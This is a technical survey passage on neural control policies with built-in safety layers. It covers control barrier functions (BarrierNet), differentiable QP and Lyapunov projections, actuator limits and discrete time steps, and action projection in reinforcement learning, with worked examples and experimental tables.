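The safety argument still works if a coefficient varies over time. In the first-order case, h(t) is at least h(0) times e raised to minus the integral of p, and this bound is non-negative for any positive p whose integral is finite. For the car, the same argument applies first to ψ₁ and then to d, so both stay non-negative. A network whose last step is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with positive outputs, therefore produces suitable coefficients for every θ. Xiao and colleagues also require the coefficients to be Lipschitz continuous, so they can't jump.

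Trainable coefficients make the class very expressive. For any d > 0, the limit on u grows without bound as p₁ and p₂ increase together, so the barrier condition can permit any action at any state short of the wall. A single evaluation of the layer therefore guarantees very little. Safety comes from enforcing the condition continuously, with coefficients that stay finite.

In the higher-order case, the theorem behind BarrierNet also assumes that the starting state satisfies ψ₁ ≥ 0, which for the car means v ≤ p₁d. At d = 10 and v = 4, this rules out any p₁ below 0.4. If p₁ = p₂ = 0.3 and the car follows its limit exactly, its distance is d(t) = (10 − t)·e^(−0.3t). It hits the wall after 10 seconds at about 0.05 m/s, so positive coefficients alone do not prevent a collision.

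A changing p₁ also adds a term to ψ̇₁, so the correct limit is u ≤ −(p₁ + p₂)v + (ṗ₁ + p₁p₂)d. In their navigation experiments, Xiao and colleagues set ṗ₁ to zero because their method holds quantities constant between time steps. Omitting this term makes the limit too loose whenever p₁ is falling. For example, when d = 10 and p₁ falls by 0.2 per second, the permitted acceleration should be 2 m/s² lower.

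### The merging and navigation experiments

The first experiment in BarrierNet was a traffic merge in which each car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. With gap z, own speed v and lead speed v₁, the barrier function is z − 1.8v and the condition on acceleration u is 1.8u ≤ v₁ − v + p(z − 1.8v). The speed difference has the opposite sign in the paper. Xiao and colleagues trained the network to imitate solutions they had computed offline, with ten models for each of two teachers.

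One teacher was an optimal controller, which reached the 1.8-second limit after about 6 seconds and then stayed at it. BarrierNet models trained on its data dipped slightly below 1.8 seconds at times, because they updated the action only at discrete moments. The other teacher was more cautious and never reached the limit, and BarrierNet models trained on its data always stayed above 1.8 seconds. Plain networks violated the limit in both cases. BarrierNet took less than 0.01 seconds to compute, compared with 30 seconds for the optimal controller.

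In the two-dimensional navigation test, a wheeled robot had to steer around a circular obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. The training data were 100 trajectories from a controller with hand-designed barriers. The robot stayed close to these trajectories under BarrierNet, swerved farther from the obstacle under a network with a fixed barrier filter, and hit it under a plain network. When the obstacle was larger than in training, the robot still avoided it under both filtered networks, because their constraints include the obstacle's size. Results were similar in a three-dimensional test with six states, three controls and a box-like obstacle, although BarrierNet imitated the training controller less accurately.

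These tests support the claim that trainable coefficients reduce unnecessary caution. But they are small, and the navigation results are plotted trajectories without collision rates or costs. Imitation also favours BarrierNet here, because a barrier layer can easily copy a teacher that uses barriers.

### Training with the filter or adding it later

A designer could instead train an ordinary network and add the QP afterwards. In *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether this reduces performance. They compared it with training through the QP and with training through a gauge map, which rescales the network's output around an interior point of the permitted set. They found that point at each state by solving a linear program. They also included model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead before every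 action.

In the cruise-control task, a car had a target speed of 30 m/s while following another car moving at 16 m/s. In the aircraft task, two aircraft with six states and four controls between them had to pass each other without coming closer than 0.5 units. Each figure is an average over five starting states.

| Policy | Cruise cost | Cruise solve time | Aircraft cost | Aircraft solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
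| Model predictive control | 269 | 3.11 s | 1,347 | 44.1 s |
| Plain network (unsafe) | 640 | 0.04 s | 712 | 0.06 s |
| Plain network, QP added later | 818 | 0.36 s | 2,558 | 1.28 s |
| Network trained with QP | 258 | 0.35 s | 1,901 | 1.30 s |
| Network trained with gauge map | 271 | 0.28 s | 2,158 | 0.74 s |

Compared with adding the QP after training, training through it cut the cost by 68% in the cruise task and 26% in the aircraft task. The 68% probably overstates the QP's effect, since the plain network was already a poor cruise controller before Yang and colleagues added the QP. The aircraft task is a cleaner comparison because the plain network had a low cost, and adding the QP after training more than tripled it.

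The gauge map gave slightly worse policies than the QP but was faster. An epoch of aircraft training took 101.5 seconds with the gauge map and 133 seconds with the QP. The plain network took 0.24 seconds, so either safety layer made training hundreds of times slower.

### Dynamics that are not affine in the action

The barrier condition is linear in u only if the dynamics are. In a standard car model, the heading changes at a rate proportional to tan u₁, where u₁ is the steering angle, so the condition contains tan u₁ and can't be a constraint in a QP. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Allen and Rus, 2023) avoids this by differentiating the condition once more. The derivative of tan u₁ is u̇₁/cos²u₁, which is linear in u̇₁. The network therefore proposes a rate of change for the action, a QP corrects that rate, and a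 differential-equation solver integrates the corrected rate to get the action. The guarantee now depends on the initial action as well as the initial state, because the original condition must hold at the start.

They trained the policy on 200 overtaking manoeuvres and tested it in 100 highway scenarios with noisy distance sensors. The smallest safety margin in any run was 0.7, while a similar network without the barrier layer reached −51.6 (a negative value means a violation). Computing each action took 0.038 seconds with an adaptive solver or 0.006 seconds with a fixed time step. Nonlinear model predictive control, which was also safe, took 1.235 seconds.

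### Larger systems

Training through a QP takes a lot of computation because the policy solves one at every time step. In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) train on batches of 32 trajectories with 50 steps each, so each update requires solving at least 1,600 QPs. They report that earlier work of this kind typically stopped at 16 state dimensions.

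Their layer solves the QP with Davis–Yin splitting, which alternates between simple projections. As in Πnet, the exact gradient comes from the equation that holds at convergence, here y = T(y, θ), where T is one iteration:

dy/dθ = (I − ∂T/∂y)⁻¹ ∂T/∂θ.

Computing the inverse takes the most computation. Jacobian-free backpropagation replaces it with the identity matrix, so the gradient is ∂T/∂θ. For example, if T(y, θ) = 0.5y + θ, the fixed point is y = 2θ and the true derivative is 2, but the approximation gives 1, which has the right sign but is half the true size. An inaccurate gradient can slow learning or lead to a worse policy, but it can't make the policy unsafe, because the layer still solves the full QP whenever it chooses an action.

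The table compares this method with standard implicit differentiation, which solves the linear system. The running cost measures effort along the way, and the terminal cost measures how far the vehicles end up from their targets.

| Vehicles | States, controls | Running / terminal cost, Jacobian-free | Running / terminal cost, implicit | Peak GPU memory, Jacobian-free / implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
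| 50 with direct speed control | 150, 150 | 82.3 / 0.749 | 75.9 / 0.128 | 565 / 122 MB |
| 6 with acceleration control | 24, 12 | 5.19 / 0.0132 | 5.46 / 0.0006 | 36 / 40 MB |
| 5 quadcopters | 60, 20 | 23.1 / 0.123 | failed | 38 / 113 MB |
| 30 quadcopters | 360, 120 | 172 / 0.182 | failed | 235 / 2,240 MB |
| 100 quadcopters | 1,200, 400 | 795 / 1.66 | failed | 1,998 MB / over 16 GB |

The approximate gradient made the largest problems feasible and had the shortest training time per epoch in the comparisons that Li and colleagues plot. But where both methods worked, implicit differentiation brought the vehicles closer to their targets. The lowest barrier values in the simulated runs stayed above zero.

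Li and colleagues also prove that training with the approximate gradient approaches a stationary point (one where the loss has no downhill direction to first order). The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and, like HardNet, a constraint matrix with full row rank. The vehicles with acceleration control can't satisfy the rank assumption, because each has three obstacle constraints but only two controls.

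### Actuator limits and invalid barriers

The guarantee also requires the QP to have a solution, which actuator limits can prevent. Suppose the car in the braking example can brake at no more than 1 m/s². At d = 10 and v = 4, it needs v²/2 = 8 metres to stop, so it is still safe. But with p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, the constraint requires braking at 1.5 m/s², so the QP has no solution.

Larger coefficients make the outcome worse. With p₁ = p₂ = 1, the QP has a solution at first and allows the car to speed up. If the car follows the limit exactly, the QP becomes infeasible after about 0.65 seconds, at d ≈ 7.2 and v ≈ 4.1. The car now needs about 8.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s even with full braking. Training could produce these coefficients, since both are positive.

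A better barrier function accounts for braking. Let h = d − v²/2, the distance left over after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is ḣ = −v(1 + u), so full braking (u = −1) makes ḣ zero and satisfies the barrier condition at every safe state. The QP is therefore feasible at all of these states for any positive p. At d = 10 and v = 4 with p = 1, it requires u ≤ −0.5.

In this form, h is a valid CBF, meaning that at every safe state some available action satisfies the condition. Many guarantees assume validity. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) calls that assumption logically empty and warns that ignoring input limits leads to controllers that require physically impossible actions. In Yang and colleagues' cruise controller, for example, the barrier function is h = z − 1.8v, where z is the gap and v is the car's speed, and the action u lies between −1 and 1. With the lead car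 at 16 m/s, their model gives ḣ = 16 − 0.82v − 4.5u, which is at most 20.5 − 0.82v. Above 25 m/s this bound is negative, so a car at the boundary can't avoid breaking the 1.8-second rule. Their test runs stayed safe, but one started at 30 m/s with a gap of 100 metres, well away from the boundary.

Changing p can't repair this, because p·h is zero at the boundary. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) proves more generally that if no available action can keep the state inside a set, no smooth function describing that set is a valid CBF. If the available actions can keep the state inside the set, a different h or α may make the condition feasible. The condition can also be infeasible with unlimited actuators, at states where the coefficient of u is zero. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) shows that raising p never fixes this problem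 for a single quadratic barrier in a linear system.

A common workaround adds a slack variable δ ≥ 0 to the barrier condition and a large penalty on δ to the objective. Li and colleagues tried this with implicit differentiation after they encountered infeasibility warnings and solver failures on the larger problems. The modified QP always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that it no longer guarantees safety. In the braking example, the modified QP returns full braking both at d = 10, where the car can still stop, and at d ≈ 7.2, where it can't.

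Other methods are meant to keep the original QP feasible. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives conditions on how the coefficients may change over time under input limits. BarrierNet imposes no such conditions on its network. The backup set method, which *Braking within Barriers* (2025) applies to vehicles, finds a smaller safe set that the available actions can keep invariant. In the braking example, that set is the region where v² ≤ 2d.

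### Wrong models and discrete time steps

The barrier condition uses f and g, so an error in either can make h fall faster than predicted. If the true ḣ can be lower than the predicted value by up to e, the same exponential argument gives h ≥ −e/p instead of h ≥ 0. With e = 0.2 and p = 1, h could fall to −0.2. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) derives bounds of this kind. When the designer underestimates the uncertainty, these bounds guarantee only that the state stays in a larger set than intended. A designer who knows e can compensate by requiring h to stay above a positive margin.

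This calculation assumes that the actuators can still deliver the corrections. A car that is 8 metres from a wall and moving at 4 m/s must brake at 1 m/s² or more to stop in time. If a wet road limits braking to 0.8 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s, and no choice of coefficients at that point can prevent it.

Discrete time steps cause a different error, because the policy holds each action for an interval Δt while the state keeps changing. For the robot with direct speed control, holding v = pd reduces the distance from d to (1 − pΔt)d, which is negative if pΔt > 1. With updates every 0.1 seconds, any p above 10 per second can cause a crash. The layer remains safe for every θ if its last step keeps p below 1/Δt, for instance by multiplying a sigmoid by 1/Δt.

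A cap on p is not enough to keep the car safe. Suppose the car is at rest 1 millimetre from the wall. With h = d − v²/2, the barrier condition at v = 0 is 0 ≥ −pd, which allows any acceleration. In continuous time, the limit would tighten as soon as the car moved, but a car that holds an acceleration of 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds travels 5 millimetres and hits the wall. The designer can instead require h ≥ 0 at the end of each interval. This is sufficient as long as the car doesn't reverse, because h never rises while the car moves forward. The condition is quadratic in u, so enforcing it requires a layer that handles general convex sets.

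## Projection onto actions that keep the system stable

A barrier condition keeps the state inside a set but doesn't make it settle, so a robot could circle its safe region forever without breaking the condition. If the goal is to come to rest at x = 0, a layer can instead require a Lyapunov function V to fall at a set rate:

V̇ ≤ −αV, with α > 0.

This implies V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt), so the state converges exponentially. The hard part is finding a V that some action can decrease at every state when the designer doesn't know the dynamics exactly. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues) takes V from robust control, which designs controllers for the worst case within stated bounds.

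### Linear differential inclusions

A linear differential inclusion describes an uncertain system by giving a set of possible rates of change at each state instead of a single one. The main version that Donti and colleagues use is

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with |w| ≤ |Cx + Du|.

The designer knows the five matrices but not the disturbance w, which can vary over time and depend on the state and action in any way. The bound on w shrinks to zero as x and u do, so the system can still come to rest.

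For example, the inclusion ẋ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x| covers every growth rate from 0.5 to 1.5. It also covers the nonlinear system ẋ = x + 0.5 sin x + u, because |sin x| ≤ |x|. The matrix D describes uncertainty about the action's effect. If the bound were |w| ≤ |u|, the disturbance could cancel every action, and no controller could stabilise the system.

For a physical system such as a cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole), w is the error of a linear approximation. Donti and colleagues fitted C and D on a grid of states and forces, with pole angles up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The bounds apply only within these ranges, so the system must start close enough to the equilibrium to be in a region where V is below some constant and that fits inside the ranges. The state never leaves that region because V falls. Donti and colleagues acknowledge that bounds fitted this way may be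 slightly inexact.

### From a matrix inequality to a controller

Robust control starts with a linear controller u = Kx and a quadratic function V = xᵀPx, where P is positive definite. In the one-state example, let V = x² and α = 1. The worst disturbance is w = 0.5x, which gives V̇ = (3 + 2K)x². This must be at most −x², so K must be −2 or lower.

With several states, K and P are both unknown matrices. Without a disturbance, the decrease condition is

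(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) + αP ⪯ 0,

where M ⪯ 0 means that xᵀMx ≤ 0 for every x. The condition contains the product PBK of two unknowns, which makes it hard to solve directly. Multiplying it on both sides by S = P⁻¹ and writing Y = KS gives

AS + SAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + αS ⪯ 0.

This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite (here semidefinite). The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, so standard solvers can find them for problems of reasonable size. The designer then recovers P = S⁻¹ and K = YS⁻¹.

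To include the disturbance, we look for a number λ ≥ 0 such that

V̇ + αV + λ(|Cx + DKx|² − |w|²) ≤ 0 for all x and w.

The bracket is non-negative for every allowed w, so this inequality implies V̇ + αV ≤ 0. The same change of variables, with μ = 1/λ, produces an LMI. Its block matrix has rows (M, N) and (Nᵀ, −μI), where M is the left side of the previous LMI plus μGGᵀ, and N = SCᵀ + YᵀDᵀ. In the one-state example with S = 1 and μ = 0.5, the LMI gives K ≤ −2, as before.

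Many pairs of K and P satisfy the LMI. Donti and colleagues choose the pair that minimises a bound on a quadratic cost of states and actions. The resulting controller is a robust version of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller for such costs.

### The set of stabilising actions

The layer keeps P but lets a neural network replace the linear controller. For any action u,

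V̇ = 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2xᵀPGw.

The last term is largest when w points along GᵀPx and has the full length |Cx + Du|. An action therefore satisfies the decrease condition for every allowed disturbance exactly when

2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2|GᵀPx|·|Cx + Du| ≤ −αxᵀPx.

The left side is the sum of a linear function of u and a multiple of a norm, so it is convex in u and the permitted actions form a convex set. The set is never empty because the LMI guarantees that u = Kx satisfies the inequality at every state.

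The policy adds the network's output to Kx and replaces the sum with the nearest permitted action. In the one-state example at x = 2, the inequality becomes u ≤ −4. If K = −2 and the network outputs 1, the sum is −3 and the layer returns −4. If the network outputs −1, the sum is −5 and the layer leaves it unchanged. The correction is never larger than the network's output, because Kx is always permitted.

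When D = 0, the condition is a single linear constraint, so the layer can use the half-space formula. Otherwise the boundary is curved, and Donti and colleagues use an iterative solver, which they differentiate in the same way as Πnet. They also derive permitted sets for systems whose matrices vary within a polytope, and for disturbances whose size doesn't shrink with the state. The state may not converge while such a disturbance lasts, so the guarantee instead limits how much the disturbance can add to the cost.

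Neither the LMI nor the projection includes actuator limits, so, as with barrier conditions, the actuators may be unable to produce any action that satisfies the decrease condition. The cart-pole bounds also assume forces of at most 10, but the projection doesn't enforce this limit. At x = 0 the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, so it permits every action, including one that pushes the system away from rest. A designer can prevent this by subtracting the network's output at x = 0 from its output at every state.

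### Costs under ordinary and worst-case disturbances

Donti and colleagues simulated two randomly generated systems with five states and three actions, a cart-pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a small power grid. They trained networks with and without the projection, using either a planner that knew the dynamics or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the worst-case test, another network generated disturbances within the bounds to maximise the cost. Each cell gives the cost under ordinary disturbances, then under worst-case ones.

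| System | LQR | Robust LQR | Plain network, planner | Plain network, PPO | Projected, planner | Projected, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, D = 0 | 373 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 16 / unstable | 21 / unstable | 69 / 1,111 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Random, D ≠ 0 | 278 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 15 / unstable | 82 / unstable | 69 / 1,855 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 36.3 / unstable | 10.2 / 42.2 | 3.6 / unstable | 7.2 / 172.1 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
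| Quadrotor | 5.4 / unstable | 13.8 / 64.8 | 2.5 / 545.7 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Power grid | 4.59 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.60 / unstable | 0.61 / unstable | 0.61 / 7.68 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Under worst-case disturbances, all five systems became unstable with ordinary LQR, four with the planner's plain network and three with PPO's. The projected policies kept every system stable during and after training. Both random systems became unstable with a network trained against an adversary but without a guarantee. The quadrotor became unstable with robust model predictive control, which Donti and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

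Under ordinary disturbances, the projected PPO policy had a cost between 16% and 87% lower than that of robust LQR. But except on the power grid, the better projected policy had two to five times the cost of the better plain network. Stability also doesn't guarantee a low worst-case cost. On the power grid, the projected policies' worst-case costs were about eight to nine times that of robust LQR.

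The half-space formula raised PPO's training time on the quadrotor from 131 to 159 minutes. On the random system with D ≠ 0, the iterative solver raised it from 101 to 1,158 minutes. These were small systems, with at most six states.

### The cost of a fixed Lyapunov function

The designer fixes P before training, which excludes stabilising policies that need a different Lyapunov function. Consider a unit mass with position p and speed v, so that ṗ = v and v̇ = u, with no disturbance. The controller u = −p − v makes V = p² + pv + v² fall at the rate V̇ = −V. The stiffer controller u = −4p − v makes W = 4p² + pv + v² fall at the rate Ẇ = −W.

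If the designer fixes V with α = 1, the layer excludes the stiffer controller. At p = 1 and v = −1, V = 1 and V̇ = −1 − u, so the layer requires u ≥ 0. The stiffer controller outputs u = −3, which the layer raises to 0. Lowering α doesn't help, because any positive α still requires u > −1. Fixing W instead would exclude the gentler controller.

More generally, the layer excludes every policy that lets V rise temporarily, even if the system would settle sooner. This exclusion probably explains part of the gap between the plain and projected networks in the table. However, the projected policies also have to withstand disturbances that the plain networks don't have to, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Some later constructions avoid the exclusion by using classes that contain all stabilising controllers.

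### Learning the Lyapunov function with the policy

Training P along with the network would break the guarantee. For the unit mass, V = p² + v² gives V̇ = 2v(p + u). At p = 1 and v = 0, V̇ is zero for every action, so the set of permitted actions is empty. The LMI rules out such a P, but an ordinary gradient step could produce one.

Stability is easier to guarantee when the dynamics are learned too. In *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2020), Kolter and Manek train a dynamics model and a Lyapunov function together, and project the model's predicted rates of change so that the function always decreases. Min, Richards and Azizan add a controller to this joint training in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023). Because the projection changes the model and not the physical system, the stability guarantee applies to a surrogate that only approximates the true dynamics,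 as Bae, Roh and Choi explain in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025).

*Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (Pauli and Barreau, 2026) instead assumes known dynamics. Its neural network V is positive away from x = 0 for every parameter value. The policy starts with the action of a stabilising linear controller and corrects it when V isn't falling fast enough. The correction is the half-space formula with a small constant ε added to the denominator to avoid division by zero where the action has no effect on V. Because of ε, the correction removes only part of any violation of the decrease condition.

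Close to x = 0, the correction shrinks faster than the linear controller's action, so the linear controller dominates. This proves local stability for every parameter value, but the size of the stable region depends on the parameters and could be very small. Proving global stability requires checking after training that the remaining violations of the decrease condition are small enough. Pauli and Barreau checked this condition on a grid and found that it failed only near the origin, but they didn't formally verify global stability.

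In a two-state test with a cubic instability, the learned policy converged from all 12 starting points inside the training region, and LQR from 4. Two controllers based on a fixed quadratic function also converged from all 12, so the test doesn't show that learning V helped. On an oscillator, one version of the learned policy had a median settling time of 6.0 seconds, compared with 18.1 seconds for a classical formula with a fixed quadratic V. However, the learned policy's largest action was about 8,600, compared with 42 for the formula. Reducing the required rate of decrease far from the origin lowered the learned policy's largest action to 29 and raised its settling time to 12.6 seconds.

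Other researchers train both functions freely and then verify the result, as Dai, Landry and colleagues did in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021). On a cart-pole, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports a region of attraction over 330 times larger than that of its best jointly trained baseline, but the formal proof took about 21 hours. For a quadrotor with 12 states, it reports simulations of more than a million trajectories but no formal proof. Training can also fail before verification begins, and *PolarNet* (2026) attributes some of these failures to networks with extra points of zero slope. No valid Lyapunov function can have such points for the class of systems the paper studies, so it proposes an architecture without them.

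In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) compare fixed and learned Lyapunov functions. They trained a neural controller with each, verified the result except very close to the equilibrium, and then enlarged the verified region as far as they could. On a pendulum, the verified region had an average area of 821 with their best learned architecture and 324 with a fixed quadratic. On a path-tracking task, the quadratic gave the larger region, with an average area of 56 compared with 24 for the learned function.

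They also varied how far the learned Lyapunov function's shape could depart from a round bowl. A more flexible function can represent more stabilising policies, but on the pendulum the certified area fell from 1,511 under the tightest limit to 232 under the loosest, with one run at each setting.

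## Action projection in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm observes a reward for each action but usually has no formula for the reward as a function of the action. A layer that replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones can go in two places. It can be the last layer of the policy, with gradients passing through it as in the previous sections. It can also be part of the environment, in which case the policy outputs a raw action and the algorithm observes only the result of the corrected one. The system receives a safe action either way, so both versions are safe for every θ as long as the projection keeps running. But training works differently in the two versions, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares them in theory and in experiments.

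### Actor-critic learning

An actor-critic method trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return, the sum of future rewards discounted by a factor β < 1 per step. One kind of critic, q(x, u), estimates the return from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards. Training moves q(x, u) towards r + βq(x′, u′), where r is the observed reward and x′ and u′ are the next state and action.

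A deterministic policy chooses one action for each state. The chain rule gives the gradient of its average return J:

∇J = E[∇_θ π_θ(x) · ∇_u q(x, u)],

where E is the average over visited states. The critic's slope shows which way to move the action, and the policy's slope shows how to change θ to move it there. TD3, the deterministic algorithm in the experiments, uses this formula.

A stochastic policy draws its action from a distribution, such as a normal distribution around the network's output. It can learn without differentiating the critic, by making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected:

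∇J = E[A · ∇_θ log π_θ(u|x)],

where the advantage A measures how much better they were. A2C, the stochastic algorithm in the experiments, uses a critic v(x) that depends only on the state. It computes A by generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the prediction errors r + βv(x′) − v(x) from the current step onwards, with decreasing weights.

### Action aliasing inside the policy

For an unsafe raw action y, the half-space formula returns z = y − a(aᵀy − b)/|a|². Differentiating it gives the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in y into a change in z:

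∂z/∂y = I − aaᵀ/|a|².

For the earlier constraint, with a = [−1; 1] and b = 0, the matrix aaᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and |a|² = 2. Every entry of the Jacobian I − aaᵀ/|a|² is therefore 0.5. The Jacobian leaves the direction [1; 1], which runs along the boundary, unchanged and maps a to zero.

The raw actions [3; 5], [2; 6] and [0; 8] all become [4; 4], so all gradient along a is lost. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and earlier work calls the lost gradient the zero-gradient problem. The zero gradient can stop learning even when a better action is safe. Suppose q = −½|z − [5; 3]|², so that the best action is [5; 3], which satisfies the constraint. At z = [4; 4] the slope of q is [1; −1], which the Jacobian maps to zero. The policy keeps outputting [3; 5], and the system keeps receiving [4; 4]. In a network, updates from other states may change this output by chance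 through the shared weights, but this state contributes no gradient.

Each additional independent active constraint removes another direction from the gradient. At a corner with as many of these constraints as action components, the projection's Jacobian is zero. If the action has only one component, any active limit makes the Jacobian zero.

### A flat critic in the environment

When the projection is part of the environment, the policy gradient contains no projection Jacobian, and the critic evaluates raw actions. The actions [3; 5], [2; 6] and [0; 8] all lead to the same reward and next state, so an exact critic is constant along this line and has zero slope along a. By the chain rule, its gradient equals the one that the in-policy version gets from an exact critic and the Jacobian, so moving the projection into the environment doesn't recover any information.

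The two versions differ in practice because the critic has errors. The in-policy version computes the Jacobian of the projection directly, so it always removes the gradient along a. A learned critic is only approximately flat outside the safe set, and its remaining slope may move the policy back into the set. For this reason, Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do more harm when the projection is part of the policy.

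The remaining gradient isn't always enough to reach the optimum. For one fixed quadrotor state, a critic was trained and the action was then moved up the critic's gradient for 50 steps. The action reached the optimum, which was safe, when there was no projection, but not when there was a projection in either place.

### When the two versions agree

Both versions have the same optimal values, because any raw policy followed by the projection is a safe policy with the same return, and any safe policy is also a raw policy that the projection leaves unchanged. Training may still reach different policies in the two versions.

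For algorithms such as A2C, even the updates are identical if both versions start with the same weights and draw the same samples. The critic v(x) doesn't take an action as input, so the advantage estimates depend only on states and rewards, which are the same in both versions. The remaining term, ∇_θ log π_θ, is evaluated at the raw action in both.

The policy gradient must use the log-probability of the raw action. Projection maps many raw actions to the same boundary point, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density to differentiate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) prove that the gradient is unbiased if it combines the raw action's log-probability with the executed action's advantage. Their proof replaces the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation that doesn't depend on θ once the sample is fixed,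 so the correction for the change of variables has zero gradient with respect to θ.

For example, suppose the raw action is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the limit is u ≤ 0, and the reward equals the executed action. Half of the samples fall below the limit, so a slight increase in the mean raises the average reward at a rate of 0.5. The formula gives this rate on average with raw actions, but gives 0.34 when executed actions are inserted into the log-probability.

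An unbiased gradient can still be too small to be useful. If the mean is 3 instead of 0, only 0.13% of samples fall below the limit, and the true gradient is 0.0013. Aliasing therefore also affects stochastic policies when most of their samples are unsafe.

For deterministic policies, Gros and colleagues show that the gradient must include the projection's Jacobian, and that omitting it generally introduces bias. But the biased gradient sometimes works better. In the example with the best action at [5; 3], the biased gradient is [1; −1], which moves the raw action back towards the safe set, while the correct gradient is zero. If the best action is unsafe, however, the biased gradient can push the raw action outwards indefinitely. Their only simulation, a two-state system with a stochastic policy, illustrates the method but doesn't measure the effect of the bias.

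They also warn against learning q without regard to safety and then projecting its best action. The projection finds the nearest safe action, which may not be the best safe one. For example, suppose the cost of an action is (z₁ − 3)² + 9(z₂ − 5)², with the same constraint z₁ ≥ z₂. Without the constraint, the lowest-cost action is [3; 5], and projecting it gives [4; 4], at a cost of 10. Minimising the cost under the constraint gives [4.8; 4.8], at a cost of 3.6.

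### Distance losses and penalty critics

When the environment performs the projection, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty w|y − z|² from the reward, where w is a chosen weight. Raw actions that lead to the same executed action then receive different rewards, so the critic is no longer flat across them. In principle the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because a policy can propose the best safe action itself and incur no penalty. A stochastic policy near a boundary is still penalized when it samples actions outside the safe set, which can push it further inside than necessary.

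A penalty in the reward can't fix the in-policy version, because its gradient still passes through the Jacobian. A common alternative adds w|y − z|² directly to the policy's loss. With y = [3; 5], z = [4; 4] and w = 0.5, this term's gradient is [−1; 1], so a step of size 0.2 moves the raw action to [3.2; 4.8]. Further steps bring it closer to [4; 4], but the distance loss is zero at the boundary, so it can't push the action inside.

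The distance loss also covers only the current step. In driving, an action permitted now may force the projection to brake hard a second later. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates all future penalties from the raw action. Its training target is w|y − z|² + βq_pen(x′, y′). The policy gradient then combines the task critic's slope, which passes through the projection, with the penalty critic's slope, which bypasses it. The penalty critic's slope can move actions into the interior of the safe set.

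### Experiments with TD3 and A2C

Markgraf and colleagues tested these versions on four tasks: stabilizing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point robot past three obstacles to a goal, and running a battery and a heat pump cheaply while keeping a house comfortable. Each result comes from seven training runs, with each trained policy tested on ten random seeds. The table gives the average returns for TD3, where higher is better. For the versions with a penalty or distance loss, it gives the result for the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2.

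| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

The plain in-policy version did much worse than the plain environment version on every task except the pendulum, because several of its runs failed to converge. Both remedies improved it on all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one of the two improved in-policy versions always matched or beat the environment version with a penalty.

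The penalty critic worked better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and energy management, where good performance and safety mostly coincide. The distance loss worked better in navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and the best safe action is often on the boundary.

Choosing the best of four weights favours the modified versions, and a poor weight can greatly reduce the return. On the pendulum, raising the environment penalty's weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered the return from −13.2 to −45.5. The distance loss was much less sensitive to its weight on this task, with returns between −8.1 and −8.8.

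With A2C, the two plain versions gave identical results, as the theory predicts. On the pendulum, both failed, with a return of −177. The distance loss raised this to −7.1, while the best reward penalty raised it to −24.6. In navigation, plain A2C had the best return, at −19.5. Adding a reward penalty with a weight of 1 lowered the return to −50.2 and raised the average number of corrections made by the projection from 57 to 100.

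The in-policy versions of TD3 took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train as the plain environment version. Most of the extra time went into differentiating the projection. The ratio was lowest in navigation, where the projection only had to place the action inside a known set. In the other tasks, the projection had to ensure that every possible next state stayed inside a safe set, which is a larger optimisation problem. Faster layers such as Πnet may reduce the extra training time.

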